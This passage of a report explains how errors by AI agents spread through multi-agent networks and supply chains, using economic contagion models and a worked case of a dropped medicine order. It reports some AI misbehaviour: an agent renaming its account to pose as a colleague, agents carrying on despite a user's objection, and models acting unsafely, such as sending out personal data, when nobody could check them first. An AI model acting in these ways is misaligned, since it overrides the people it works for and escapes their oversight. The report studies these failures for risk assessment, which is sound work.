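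Agents may not act on evidence of an error, even when it is available. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, using Anthropic's model Claude to read and label the record of each. The original mistake typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error. Because the sample includes only failed runs, these figures do not show how often correction works in general.

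Wang and colleagues also found that returning the agents to an earlier saved state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. Restoring a saved state also doesn't undo changes to other systems. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for a reply until the run ended 81 turns later. Resetting the agent's memory would have left the wrong name in the company's system.

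### More links bring more checks and more exposure

An operator could respond to these findings by having more agents check one another, but every added link is also a route for errors. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) gives the conditions under which a network can have enough links for accuracy but not so many that errors multiply.

Their model separates receiving a false claim from repeating it, and gives agents three opportunities to stop it. An agent can verify the facts before the claim arrives, reject the claim on receipt, or correct itself after passing it on. In the simplest version, with similar agents and two-way links, an error grows if R is above 1:

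R = q × τ × ρ

Here *q* is the chance that an agent adopts a claim it is exposed to, and τ is how much, on average, an agent spreading the claim exposes each neighbour to it before correcting itself. Earlier verification and rejection lower *q*, while faster self-correction lowers τ. The model by Xie and colleagues combines all forms of recovery in δ, so it cannot show which kind of check would help most.

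Niu and colleagues model the benefit of links by having each agent take a majority vote among its own answer and its neighbours' answers. If each answer is independently right 65% of the time, an agent needs 16 neighbours to reach 90% accuracy. In their example of 32 agents, τ is 0.12. If agents adopt a third of the false claims they are exposed to, R is 0.64 with 16 neighbours each and stays below 1 up to 24 neighbours. If they adopt two thirds, R is already 1.28 with 16 neighbours, so no network of this kind can both reach 90% accuracy and keep errors from spreading.

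The vote works this well only if the agents make their mistakes independently. If 17 agents run on the same model or read the same wrong stock figure, they may all be wrong together. This is a common-cause failure, and adding more votes would not reveal it.

The result also depends on whether adding a link weakens the sender's other links. If an agent sends its full answer to everyone, each added link exposes another agent. If it must divide a fixed amount of communication among its recipients, each link gets weaker as the number of recipients grows. Niu and colleagues prove that in this second case R doesn't depend on the number of links in the network, as long as all agents are equally susceptible and each sends to at least one other. The last agent in a one-way chain sends to nobody, so this proof does not cover the chain either.

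One experiment tested how the number of links between agents affects the spread of an error, using six copies of the model grok-4.3 on 36 invented tasks with one false answer planted in each. When each agent had two neighbours, an average of 0.67 neighbours adopted the false answer straight away. This rose to 1.33 with four neighbours and 1.67 with five. In the 12 tasks that ran to the end, the false answer reached 20% of the other agents when each agent had two neighbours, and 33% when each had four or five.

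Exactly one third of exposed neighbours adopted the error every time because of the experiment's design. Each agent saw a reliability figure for its own source and another for its neighbour's report. The false report always showed 80%, and two of the six agents had sources below that. In all 420 decisions, the model chose whichever had the higher figure. The experiment therefore confirms that more links expose more agents, but it does not measure how readily agents adopt one another's mistakes in ordinary work.

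### Spread inside the system and harm outside it

These experiments measure wrong answers, copied text or slow services inside a system. None of them measures what people lose as a result, and how far an error spreads is a poor guide to that loss. Suppose the wholesaler divides its ordering among five agents in a chain. If the first agent misspells a warehouse's name and the others copy it, the error reaches all five agents but may do no harm. If the fifth agent leaves the patients' medicine out of the final order, the error reaches only one agent, but 500 people may go without their tablets.

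Experiments also don't measure how harm grows over time, because they end when the agents finish, usually within minutes. A dropped order, for example, does more harm the longer it goes unnoticed.

Omissions are a particular problem because a missing line leaves no text to trace, unlike the codeword that Xie and colleagues followed. Jamshidi and colleagues did record deletions, but deleting an unsupported claim counts as progress in their study because it lowers the average score. Leaving out a doubtful sentence is often sensible in an encyclopaedia answer, but an agent that removes a line from a purchase order because it cannot find support for it may have dropped somebody's medicine. The manufacturer's system would process the shorter order without any fault, and the loss would then spread through firms that buy from one another.

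## How a disruption spreads through firms and shared suppliers

Economists modelled how losses pass between businesses long before anyone used AI agents. Their models start from a disruption, whatever its cause, so an analyst can apply them to a dropped order as well as an earthquake. The models differ in how precisely they show who bears the losses.

### Losses between sectors

Wassily Leontief won a Nobel Prize in 1973 for the input-output model, which describes an economy through what each industry buys from the others. Haimes and Jiang (2001), in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, adapted it to failures of critical infrastructure. Haimes, Horowitz and colleagues (2005), in *Inoperability Input-Output Model for Interdependent Infrastructure Sectors*, then set out the theory in full. "Inoperability" is the share of its planned output that a sector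 loses, from 0 (working normally) to 1 (stopped). The model is a single equation:

q = A\*q + c\*

In *Estimating Workforce-Related Economic Impact of a Pandemic on the Commonwealth of Virginia* (Orsi and Santos, 2009), a sector's direct loss, c\*, is the fall in final demand (purchases by households, for example) divided by the sector's planned output. A\* contains the weights that link the sectors, and q is each sector's total loss, including knock-on effects.

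Suppose that wholesaling loses 20% directly. Road haulage depends on wholesaling with a weight of 0.5, and wholesaling depends on haulage with a weight of 0.1. Then:

q₁ = 0.1 × q₂ + 0.2

q₂ = 0.5 × q₁

Substituting the second line into the first gives q₁ = 0.2 ÷ 0.95, so wholesaling loses about 21.1% and haulage about 10.5%. Following the loss back and forth between the sectors gives the same result. The hauliers first lose 10%, which reduces the wholesalers' output by another 1%, which reduces the hauliers' output by another 0.5%, and so on. If wholesaling normally produces £10 billion a year and haulage £4 billion, they lose about £2.1 billion and £420 million.

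*Assessing the Sensitivities of Input–Output Methods*, which applies the model to power cuts, gives the standard formula for the weights. Each weight is the share of its output that one sector sells to another. Haulage has a weight of 0.5 because hauliers sell half their services to wholesalers. The loss therefore spreads from customers to suppliers, whereas a dropped medicine order does most of its harm from supplier to customer. In this form, the model would count the manufacturer's lost sale but not the pharmacies' shortages.

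A dynamic version adds time:

q(t+1) = q(t) + K[A\*q(t) + c\*(t) − q(t)]

K sets how quickly each sector recovers. If K is 0.1 a day and there is no other disruption, a 20% loss shrinks to 18% the next day and to about 2% after 22 days. Orsi and Santos simulated a four-week pandemic that infects 15% of Virginia's population. The average loss was $4.6 billion, and it took 63 days after the pandemic ended for every sector's inoperability to fall to 1% of its peak.

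The model's main practical advantage is that governments already publish the tables it needs. But it reports losses only by sector, such as "ambulatory health care services", and losses at 40 pharmacies would barely change that sector's figure. Financial losses can also be a poor guide to priorities. In Virginia, "other services" lost the most, partly because the sector includes all federal employees. Orsi and Santos caution that hospitals may matter more than their losses suggest, because they help contain the outbreak.

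### Losses between firms

A tax record of a sale can show who sold to whom and for how much. Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, used value added tax records to reconstruct the supply links among 91,595 Hungarian firms in 2017. They simulated the complete failure of each firm in turn and followed the loss to its customers and suppliers, then to theirs, until production levels stopped changing noticeably. The result is the firm's economic systemic risk index:

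ESRI = Σ (a firm's share of all sales in the network) × (the share of its output that it loses)

The sum covers every firm, so an index of 0.23 means that the firm's failure would affect about 23% of the network's output. Despite the word "risk", the index measures only the consequences if the firm fails, not how likely it is to fail.

How far a loss spreads depends partly on which inputs are essential. A tyre factory cannot run without rubber but can manage for a while without consultants. If half of an essential input disappears, the factory loses half its output, however much it has of everything else. Losing a non-essential input reduces output only by that input's share of total purchases. Diem and colleagues assign these categories by industry. They treat physical goods as essential to firms that make physical goods, and no inputs as essential to shops, wholesalers or service firms.

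The other rule concerns how easily a customer can replace a failed supplier. The model multiplies the customer's loss by a factor equal to the supplier's normal sales divided by the sales of the firms still running in its industry, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose a supplier with 20% of the rubber market provides 60% of a factory's rubber. When it fails, the factor is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25, so the factory loses 15% of its output. If the supplier had half the market, the factor would be 1 and the factory would lose 60%.

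Very few firms had a high index. Thirty-two of them, or 0.035%, had values of around 0.23, and together they made up 45% of the total for all firms. The top 100 made up 74%. A firm's size was a poor predictor of whether it was among the 32. About two thirds of the 32 depended on one another so heavily that the failure of any one would bring down the rest, and the others were mostly small firms that supplied them. Twelve of the 32 firms in the 2016 group were no longer in it by 2017.

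These results depend heavily on the replacement rule. Without it, the top group would contain 743 firms, with an index of about 0.30. Diem and colleagues recommend using the index to rank firms rather than to forecast lost output.

Firm-level data can reveal differences that are lost in sector tables. Diem and colleagues compared two shocks to Hungarian electronics makers, one that stopped firm A completely and one that cut firm B's production by 59%. Each amounted to an 18% shock to the sector, so an input-output model would treat them as identical. In the firm network, they hit very different industries because the two firms shared few types of supplier or customer.

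The medicines example shows that the rules can understate losses. If the wholesaler, which has 5% of its market, stopped trading altogether, the replacement factor would be 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.05. In the model, a pharmacy that bought everything from it would therefore lose only about 5% of its output. In reality, the ten pharmacies with no other supplier would run out of stock. The model also leaves out patients, because its network contains only firms.

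Someone with the original tax records could name the firms that would lose, but Diem and colleagues worked with anonymised data and could not publish names. Reisch, Heiler and colleagues (2022) report in *Monitoring supply networks from mobile phone data* that most countries do not have such data in usable form, and they reconstructed supply links from telephone records instead.

### Thresholds and debts

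In 2002, the sociologist Duncan Watts published a model of how fads and rumours spread, which researchers have since applied to other kinds of cascade. In the model, as described in *Cascades on a class of clustered random networks* (2010), a node switches on when the fraction of its neighbours already on exceeds its threshold, and it never switches off. In a supply chain, "on" can mean "failed", and a pharmacy's neighbours are its suppliers. If the threshold is 0.5, a pharmacy with two suppliers survives the failure of one, because half is not more than 0.5, but a pharmacy with only one supplier fails when that supplier does.

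For a large random network where every node has the same threshold φ, *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) gives the condition for a small failure to spread widely:

φ < 1 ÷ ⟨k⟩

Here ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links per node. With four links on average, the threshold must be below 0.25 for a cascade to start, because one failed neighbour is a quarter of a node's links. Once the network is connected enough for a cascade to travel at all, more links make each failure matter less and a cascade harder to start. False claims among agents spread more easily with more links, because each one was another chance to pick up the claim. A pharmacy with two suppliers can manage if one fails, but an agent can be worse off with a second source of information if it believes whichever source is wrong.

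In the threshold model, a firm either works or fails. DebtRank, which Battiston and colleagues introduced in 2012 for financial networks, also lets partial damage spread. Suppose bank A fails owing £2 million to bank B, which has £10 million of capital. The loan is a fifth of B's capital, so B's distress is 0.2. Bank C also has £10 million of capital and has lent B £5 million. That loan is half of C's capital, so C takes on half of B's distress, or 0.1. Each bank passes on its distress only once, so a loop of loans doesn't count the same loss repeatedly.

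*Inequality in economic shock exposures across the global firm-level supply network* adapts this method to supply chains. One step in the calculation produces a table with a row for each firm that might fail and a column for each firm that might suffer. Each row shows every firm that a failure would hurt, which is more useful to third parties than a single score. But the data lacked the firms' sizes and the value of their sales, so every link had to count equally. National data can be better. *Identifying Systemically Important Companies by Using the Credit Network* (Poledna, Hinteregger and Thurner, 2018) covered 50,159 Austrian firms and banks and about 80% of what firms owed to banks.

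| Model | What the analyst needs to know | Whom it can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output | Sales between sectors and the direct loss to each | Sectors |
| Firm network | Sales between firms, their industries and which inputs are essential | Firms |
| Threshold | Links between firms and how many failed suppliers each can survive | Firms in a real network, but only the number of failures in a random one |
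| DebtRank | Loans or sales between firms and how much loss each can absorb | Banks or firms |

An analyst could add the 500 patients to any of the last three models as extra nodes. The analyst would need to find out which pharmacy each patient uses and how many days' worth of tablets they keep at home, because tax records and loan books don't include this information.

### Many operators with one flaw

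Firms that have no dealings with one another can suffer a common-cause failure, just as agents that run on the same model can. The four methods in the table can reveal it only if the analyst includes the AI model, supplier or flaw that the firms share.

Suppose 1,000 wholesalers like the one in the example use ordering agents, and each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dropping the medicine order in a given month. In the first case, the agents fail independently. In the second, they all run on the same model, and a tenth of each agent's chance of failure comes from a flaw that would make them all fail at once.

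| | Independent failures | One tenth from a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given wholesaler fails in a month | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected loss across all 1,000 per month | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| Chance that at least one fails in a month | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Chance that ten or more fail in the same month | About 1 in 40 quadrillion | About 1 in 100,000 |

An analyst who assumes independence gets the expected loss right but treats the worst case, in which all 1,000 fail and the loss is £2 billion, as almost impossible. The analyst would not discover the mistake from experience, because months with a failure are slightly rarer in the second case and the shared flaw appears on average only once in about 8,000 years.

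Even £2 billion may be too low, because it assumes that the 30 pharmacies with another supplier are safe. That supplier may be using the same agent, and a second supplier is a much weaker safeguard if it can fail for the same reason as the first. If both suppliers fail and each of those 30 pharmacies also has 50 patients who take the medicine, the number who go without it at this wholesaler's 40 pharmacies rises from 500 to 2,000.

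### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers running its software. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew it in under an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. Airlines, banks and hospitals were disrupted on the same day because they had bought the same product. The failure did not involve an AI agent.

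Parametrix, which monitors and insures against cloud outages, estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of it. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, put insured losses worldwide at between $400 million and $1.5 billion. Delta Air Lines, which later sued CrowdStrike, put its own cost at about $500 million. These figures measure different things, so they can't be added together. They also leave out harm to individuals, such as a passenger who missed a funeral or a patient whose operation was postponed.

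The firm-network model would have badly underestimated this outage. The rules that Diem and colleagues use classify software as a service and treat no service as essential. In the model, an airline that spends 0.1% of its purchasing budget on security software would therefore lose at most 0.1% of its output if the supplier failed. An AI model rented from a developer would also count as a service, so the same rules would greatly understate what an operator could lose by depending on it.

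### Models of AI suppliers

An operator may not know how many others depend on the same AI developer. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which concerns UK financial regulation, argues that firms can't see this shared dependency from their own position or reduce it with their own controls. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80%, and warns that a flaw introduced by one of them could quickly reach every application built on its models. It also gives two reasons why the danger may be smaller than that share suggests: each developer maintains several families of models that fail in different ways, and frequent updates give hidden flaws less time to build up.

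In *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, Leytes (2026) simulates an attack on a company that supplies AI services to banks. The invented network has 60 suppliers and 220 banks, and the most important supplier serves 194 of the banks. A compromised supplier can disrupt the banks it serves. A disrupted bank then passes losses to the banks exposed to it, some of which fail.

When the attack begins at one of the most important suppliers, it disrupts an average of 128 banks at its peak, and about eight fail. When it begins at ten minor suppliers at once, it disrupts about 27 banks and causes almost no financial loss. Leytes concludes that the damage depends on how concentrated the market is rather than how many suppliers are compromised.

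That conclusion is plausible, but another assumption also has a large effect. In each time step, a compromised supplier has a 10% chance of infecting any other supplier that shares a bank with it. Because each supplier shares a bank with about 41 others and recovers with a probability of 0.18 per step, one compromised supplier would infect about 23 others before recovering (0.10 × 41 ÷ 0.18). An attack that starts at a top supplier reaches 43 of the 60 at its peak. But two software companies that share a customer may have no technical connection, so much of the simulated damage may come from this spread rather than from dependence on one large supplier. Leytes says none of the figures should be read as a forecast for a real institution.

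The simulation counts a bank's customers but doesn't model what happens to them. In one worked scenario, the attack affects 132 million customers, and someone who cannot pay the rent is counted the same as someone who never notices.

Using a real network would avoid some of these problems. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) presents one compiled from more than 13,000 public documents, such as news articles and press releases. It contains about 9,700 organisations and records relationships such as who supplies models, chips, data or money to whom. An analyst could use it to look for suppliers that many others depend on. But the search started from 36 large model developers, so coverage is best around them, and public documents leave out private deals. A medicines wholesaler that rents a model without announcing it would probably be missing, along with the pharmacies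 it supplies.

### The November 2026 outages

Several US services failed in the week from 12 November 2026. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists a Microsoft outage that disrupted email for millions of people, a nationwide halt to flights, problems for Chase customers trying to access their money, and failures at Apple and on the classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA). Most of the organisations blamed failed system upgrades, and none called its outage an attack.

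The most likely common factor in the recent outages is a rush to fix security flaws. AI models have made these flaws much faster to find, and attackers have similar tools, so companies feel pressure to install fixes, called patches, immediately. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. A security executive quoted in Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) says emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing.

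The evidence that botched patches caused the outages is stronger for some outages than for others. Stanciuc reports that three unnamed people told The Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had privately given members of Congress this explanation. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team then linked botched patches to the NSA and bank outages (Forlini, 2026, *A failure of implementation*). Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, later publicly blamed the patching (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). The explanation suits the banks, because it makes an outage look like a side effect of protecting customers. For the other outages, the evidence is mostly expert opinion.

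AI played an indirect part in these outages by finding flaws, which organisations then patched. The patches seem to have overwhelmed or broken their systems. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, suggests a larger role for AI, but the article describes the same chain of events. Nobody has shown that an AI agent's failure caused any of these outages.

Reuters reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee there was no indication so far that the outages were connected, while Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that company patches were causing short-term disruption. Both statements can be true. The organisations may have been under the same pressure to change their systems quickly even if, unlike CrowdStrike's customers, they had no faulty program in common. A list of shared suppliers would not reveal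 this looser kind of common cause.

The outages also complicate the case for faster patching. In Leytes's simulation, doubling the time suppliers take to install patches raises the number of disrupted banks from 128 to 152. But patches in the simulation never break anything, so installing them faster can only help. Delaying patches does harm too, though. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, quoted by Forlini, compares patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse.

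Travellers and bank customers bore part of the loss, although they had no say in how quickly anyone installed a patch. Moynihan assured customers that their money was safe, but this would not have helped someone who needed to pay a bill that day. The people who approved the patches may not have known whom they were putting at risk. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches".

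## Drawing a map of consequences for one agent

A consequence map records who would lose what, and by which route, if a given failure happened. If an AI agent's operator drew one first, the person who approves the agent's permissions could see more of what the agent touches. No established standard exists for drawing one, so the steps below combine existing practices. Engineers assume a failure and study what follows, network modellers trace dependants, and ethicists ask who decides and who bears the risk. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) comes closest to combining these practices, in a framework for deciding whether an organisation should use an AI system.

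### Six steps and a sum

1. List what the agent can change, and what people rely on it to do. The agent's permissions supply the first half of the list. The second half covers failures in which the agent leaves something out.
2. Assume one specific failure, without asking how likely it is.
3. Trace the dependants, starting with whatever uses the agent's output and continuing to whatever depends on that. Each becomes a node on the map.
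4. List the bearers at each node, including people who have no contract with the operator.
5. Estimate what each group would lose at each node, how long the loss would last and whether anyone could undo it.
6. Record who could stop or repair the failure at each node, and when they would find out about it.

Srivastava's "consequence register" records much of the same information. Each entry describes a harmful scenario, the affected parties, and the harm's severity, reach, duration and reversibility. A severe or irreversible harm stays in the high class even if a safeguard exists, much as FEMA rates a dam without counting on evacuation.

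Srivastava also splits expected loss into three factors, which are the chance of a failure, the chance that it leads to harm once the safeguards have acted, and the severity of that harm. Without the first factor, this is the conditional consequence. The formula has no term for who suffers the harm, so a consequence map repeats the calculation for each group. For a group *g* and a failure *F*:

expected loss of g, given F = Σ P(v | F) × ℓ_g(v)

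The sum covers every node *v*. P(v | F) is the probability that the failure disrupts that node, and an analyst can estimate it with the models of how errors and disruptions spread. ℓ_g(v) is what the group loses if the node is disrupted.

The sum holds even if nodes tend to fail together, because expected values add whether or not failures are independent. But the analyst must count each loss only once. A patient who uses two pharmacies goes without medicine only if both run out, so counting a loss at each pharmacy would overstate the harm.

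Srivastava, an independent researcher, demonstrates the framework on an invented refund agent and says that no part of it has been empirically validated.

### The map for the dropped order

Suppose the medicines wholesaler's agent leaves one medicine out of an order, and nobody notices until the shelves are empty. The ten pharmacies with no other supplier are certain to run out. The other 30 can order elsewhere, but there is a 2% chance that their other supplier is short too. An empty shelf costs a pharmacy £500. Each pharmacy has 50 patients who take the medicine, and the loss per patient is again an illustrative £4,000.

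| Node | Chance of disruption | Wholesaler's loss | Pharmacies' loss | Patients' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler's warehouse | 1 | £10,000 | £0 | £0 |
| 10 pharmacies with no other supplier | 1 | £0 | £5,000 | £2,000,000 |
| 30 pharmacies with another supplier | 0.02 | £0 | £15,000 | £6,000,000 |
| Expected loss, given the failure | | £10,000 | £5,300 | £2,120,000 |

The patients' total is £120,000 higher than the earlier figure of £2,000,000, which was based on the 30 pharmacies being safe. If all 30 use the same second supplier, that £120,000 represents a 2% chance that 1,500 people go without their medicine at the same time. A fuller map would add a column for strangers.

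The second half of the map records time and control. The durations here are also invented.

| Node | How long the problem lasts | Can anyone undo the loss? | Who could act, and when they would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Until the next order, a week later | Yes, by ordering late | The wholesaler's staff, but nothing alerts them |
| Warehouse | Three days after a late order | Mostly, with money | The wholesaler and manufacturer, once the stock has gone |
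| Pharmacy | One more day | Mostly, with money | The pharmacist, when a delivery arrives without the tablets |
| Patient | Until the tablets return, or longer in case of illness | Not if the patient falls seriously ill | The pharmacist or a doctor, when the patient asks for help |

The wholesaler's staff could correct the mistake at almost no cost, but they have no reason to look for it. By the time a pharmacist finds out, only slower and more expensive remedies are left.

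*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) covers 695 cases in which something went wrong between people and agents. The failure went undetected in 152 of them, and in 38 of those the agent carried the error into its later actions. In 42 cases, an attempt to intervene or hand over control failed, most often because the agent carried on despite the user's objection. Because every case involved a failure, these counts don't show how often people catch mistakes in ordinary use. They do suggest that the last column should record the person's name, how they would find out about a failure, and whether their stop button works.

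Sometimes the person who could act does not know whom to contact, as with the untraceable price-monitoring agent that Chocron and colleagues describe. That agent also makes the service worse for the company's other users, who know even less about the cause.

Firms can settle some of this in advance. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) suggests that the parties to an agreement between agents record, before signing, each assumption they still rely on, who accepts responsibility for it and what they will do if it fails. The wholesaler and manufacturer could agree this way on how to handle a late order. The paper also warns that an agreement "may serve its parties while harming others", which could include the patients, since they would not be parties to this one.

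### What a single total hides

The three groups' losses total £2,135,300. Patients bear 99% of that and the wholesaler less than half of one per cent, but the total doesn't show this split. The total also stays the same when a loss moves from one group to another. For example, if half of the wholesaler's £10,000 loss were refunds to pharmacies and it stopped paying them, its loss would halve and the pharmacies' loss would nearly double.

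Some methods for rating agents combine everything into one number. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve kinds of risk and averages the scores. An agent with eleven scores of 1 and one of 3 would average 1.17, close to the safest possible result, so the framework also uses the highest score in its final rating. That rating still doesn't show who would be harmed. *AURA* (2025) breaks an agent's work into actions, has a language model score the risks of each, and combines the scores into summary figures. It also keeps a profile of the separate risks, which is more useful for finding where the danger lies.

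Srivastava rejects any composite score and does not convert non-financial harm into money to add it to financial loss. That would rule out the £4,000 per patient, but the map works without it because each group's loss can have its own unit. If each affected patient went without tablets for four days, the patients' expected loss would be 2,120 patient-days and the wholesaler's would still be £10,000, so nobody could add the columns by accident. The wholesaler would still have to decide how much to spend on preventing those 2,120 patient-days, and that amount would imply a price for them.

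### Four missing pharmacies

Suppose the assessor does not know that four of the ten dependent pharmacies lack another supplier. The assessor would then group those four with the 30 pharmacies in the third row of the table, which have a 2% chance of running out. The map would show 300 patients who are certain to go without their medicine instead of 500, and the patients' expected loss would fall from £2,120,000 to £1,336,000.

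The wholesaler might then pay for spare stock at the six pharmacies it believes are dependent. This would protect 300 people and leave 200 as exposed as before, even though the problem would look nearly solved on the map.

Manivannan (2026), in *BoardroomAI*, measured how much a similar tracing method misses when its information is incomplete. The software stores a group's decision as a graph that links conclusions to the evidence, assumptions and constraints they depend on, such as a budget. When someone changes the budget, the software follows the links to find which conclusions need review. On 600 computer-generated graphs with every link in place, it found exactly the right set each time. Manivannan then deleted links at random and ran 240 cases at each level of deletion.

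| Links deleted | Affected items found, on average | Cases in which the software found them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 96.1% | 81.3% |
| 10% | 90.6% | 60.4% |
| 20% | 85.1% | 47.1% |
| 30% | 75.1% | 23.8% |

With 10% of the links missing, the software still found 90% of the affected items on average, but its list was incomplete in about 40% of cases. The list never included unaffected items, because deleting a link cannot create a false route. Manivannan had switched off a fallback that redoes the whole analysis when the graph seems unreliable, so the software might do better in practice. The test also used artificial graphs of decisions, and the results could differ for a supply chain.

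The pharmacy mistake is different because the assessor gave four pharmacies a false link to a second supplier, and Manivannan did not test false links. The mistake is also not random. It affects only four of the 40 pharmacies (10%) but leaves out 40% of the patients who are certain to go without, because these are the pharmacies where dependence matters most.

Studies of real supply networks also suggest that small mapping errors can matter. *Inferring supply networks from mobile phone data* (2021) estimated how much of an economy each firm's failure would disrupt. For moderately important firms, the estimate depended strongly on the direction of one or a few links.

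Missing links can also make a map overstate the damage. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2025), in *Reconstructing Large-Scale Production Networks*, used public data on trade between sectors and firm sizes to reconstruct the networks of six countries. Links worth less than 1% of a buyer's spending carried between 88% and 99% of the reach from a firm to its customers' customers, so a map of only major suppliers would miss most of the routes by which a loss could travel. Yet the networks without these small links overstated the damage from a firm's failure, by a factor of ten or more for the most damaging failures. The effect of a gap plausibly depends on what is missing. Omitting a customer leaves out someone who would bear the loss, while omitting a pharmacy's second supplier makes the pharmacy look more dependent on the first than it is.

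The reconstructed networks would not help the wholesaler find its ten pharmacies, because their links are statistical estimates of who probably trades with whom. Phoning the pharmacies would work better, and the wholesaler can draw a provisional map before they have all answered. Suppose six pharmacies say they have no other supplier, 20 say they have one, and 14 do not reply. Between 300 and 1,000 patients then depend on the order. This wide range includes the true figure of 500 and shows how much the 14 missing answers matter.

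### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed method for tracing how an AI system leads to harm. The method takes a kind of assessment that nuclear engineers use and adapts it to general-purpose AI, for which there are few records of past failures. Each risk pathway has six elements, which the table applies to the dropped order.

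| Element of the pathway | In the dropped order |
|---|---|
| Source aspect: a capability, area of knowledge or form of access | The agent can place purchase orders |
| Hazard next to the source | The agent leaves out a medicine |
| Intermediate steps | The warehouse runs out, then the pharmacies |
| Propagation operator: how the harm spreads or grows | "Allocation", in which a system's role in distributing goods leaves some people short |
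| Hazard next to the harm | Patients cannot collect their tablets |
| Terminal aspect: what the harm affects | Patients' health |

Assessors can trace a pathway in either direction. If they start from the agent, they will reach the pharmacies in the wholesaler's records and may stop there. If they start from a patient without tablets and ask what could have caused this, they are more likely to ask where else the pharmacy could have bought the tablets, which could expose the mistake about the four pharmacies.

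The assessors place each outcome in one of six severity bands. The lowest starts at one death or $10 million of damage, the second at 20 deaths or $200 million, and the highest at 500 million deaths. The patients' £2.12 million loss is below the lowest band's financial threshold, but a single death would put the dropped order in that band.

Likelihood also has bands, most of which cover a factor of ten. A failure with a 1 in 10,000 chance each month has about a 1 in 830 chance over a year, which falls in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A spreadsheet converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9 and shows the highest level, so that minor scenarios cannot offset a serious one.

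Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands because exact probabilities would imply more knowledge than anyone has. They also divide each scenario into steps and have assessors record the evidence, the assumptions and how far the result would change if an assumption were wrong. In the medicines case, the log might show that the assessor assumed 34 pharmacies had a second supplier but had no evidence for four of them. If those four had none, the estimate would rise by 200 patients. Readers of the log could phone those four pharmacies to check.

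When team members' estimates differ widely, they compare their reasoning and revise. The team then uses the highest remaining estimate to avoid understating the risk. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that the results are still subjective and, for rare events, hard to check.

The method only partly separates harms by who bears them. It sorts them by whether they affect individuals, society or the natural world, with subdivisions such as bodily health, privacy and economic opportunity. A patient and a pharmacist who both lost money would fall under the same heading. The severity bands also mix bearers, because the lowest one treats a death and $10 million of damage as equivalent, whoever suffers them. Two of the propagation operators, "skew" and "allocation", concern harm that falls unevenly. Assessors can also define their own categories for the final report, and could create one for each group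 of bearers, but the method does not require this. It prioritizes breadth and focuses on dangers to society as a whole, so the distinction between a wholesaler and its customers may seem minor.

### Scale, dependency and reversibility

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) defines several of the properties that a consequence map has to record. It tests whether a model responds to these properties, but does not score an agent's actions for them, and it is separate from AURA despite its name. The researchers take a record of an agent at work, change one feature of the situation, and ask the model for its next step, which a panel of language models labels safe or unsafe.

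Six features vary. Scale is the number of people, files or systems an action touches directly. System dependency is how far others rely on what it touches. Reversibility is how far anyone can restore things afterwards, in practice as well as technically, so a leaked secret is irreversible even if someone deletes the post. The other three are the harmfulness of the action's direct output, the vulnerability of the target, and whether anyone can check the action before it takes effect.

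By these definitions, dropping the order is a small-scale action because it affects one order to one manufacturer. The 500 patients count only under system dependency, so an operator who required approval only for large-scale actions would never review this action.

Shang and colleagues tested 20 models on 1,249 items. On items where the model could not safely do what the user asked, 60% of actions were unsafe when the researchers had changed the oversight, 57% when they had changed the scale, and 38% when they had changed the harmfulness of the output, averaged over a selection of the models. In 86 cases where a model had acted safely in the original situation, 45 led to unsafe actions when nobody could check the action first. Changing the scale had the same effect in 14 of 78 such cases. In one example, models that had withheld customers' personal data sent it out after the user approved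 the transfer in advance and became unavailable.

These figures depend on the judges, a panel of five language models that agreed with human reviewers on 79% of a sample of safety labels. Newer models may also do better. Still, the results suggest that the map's last column affects the chance of failure as well as its consequences. If the wholesaler removes an approval step because its agent seems reliable, it loses the check and may also make the agent more likely to act unsafely.

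### Why nobody can draw the map alone

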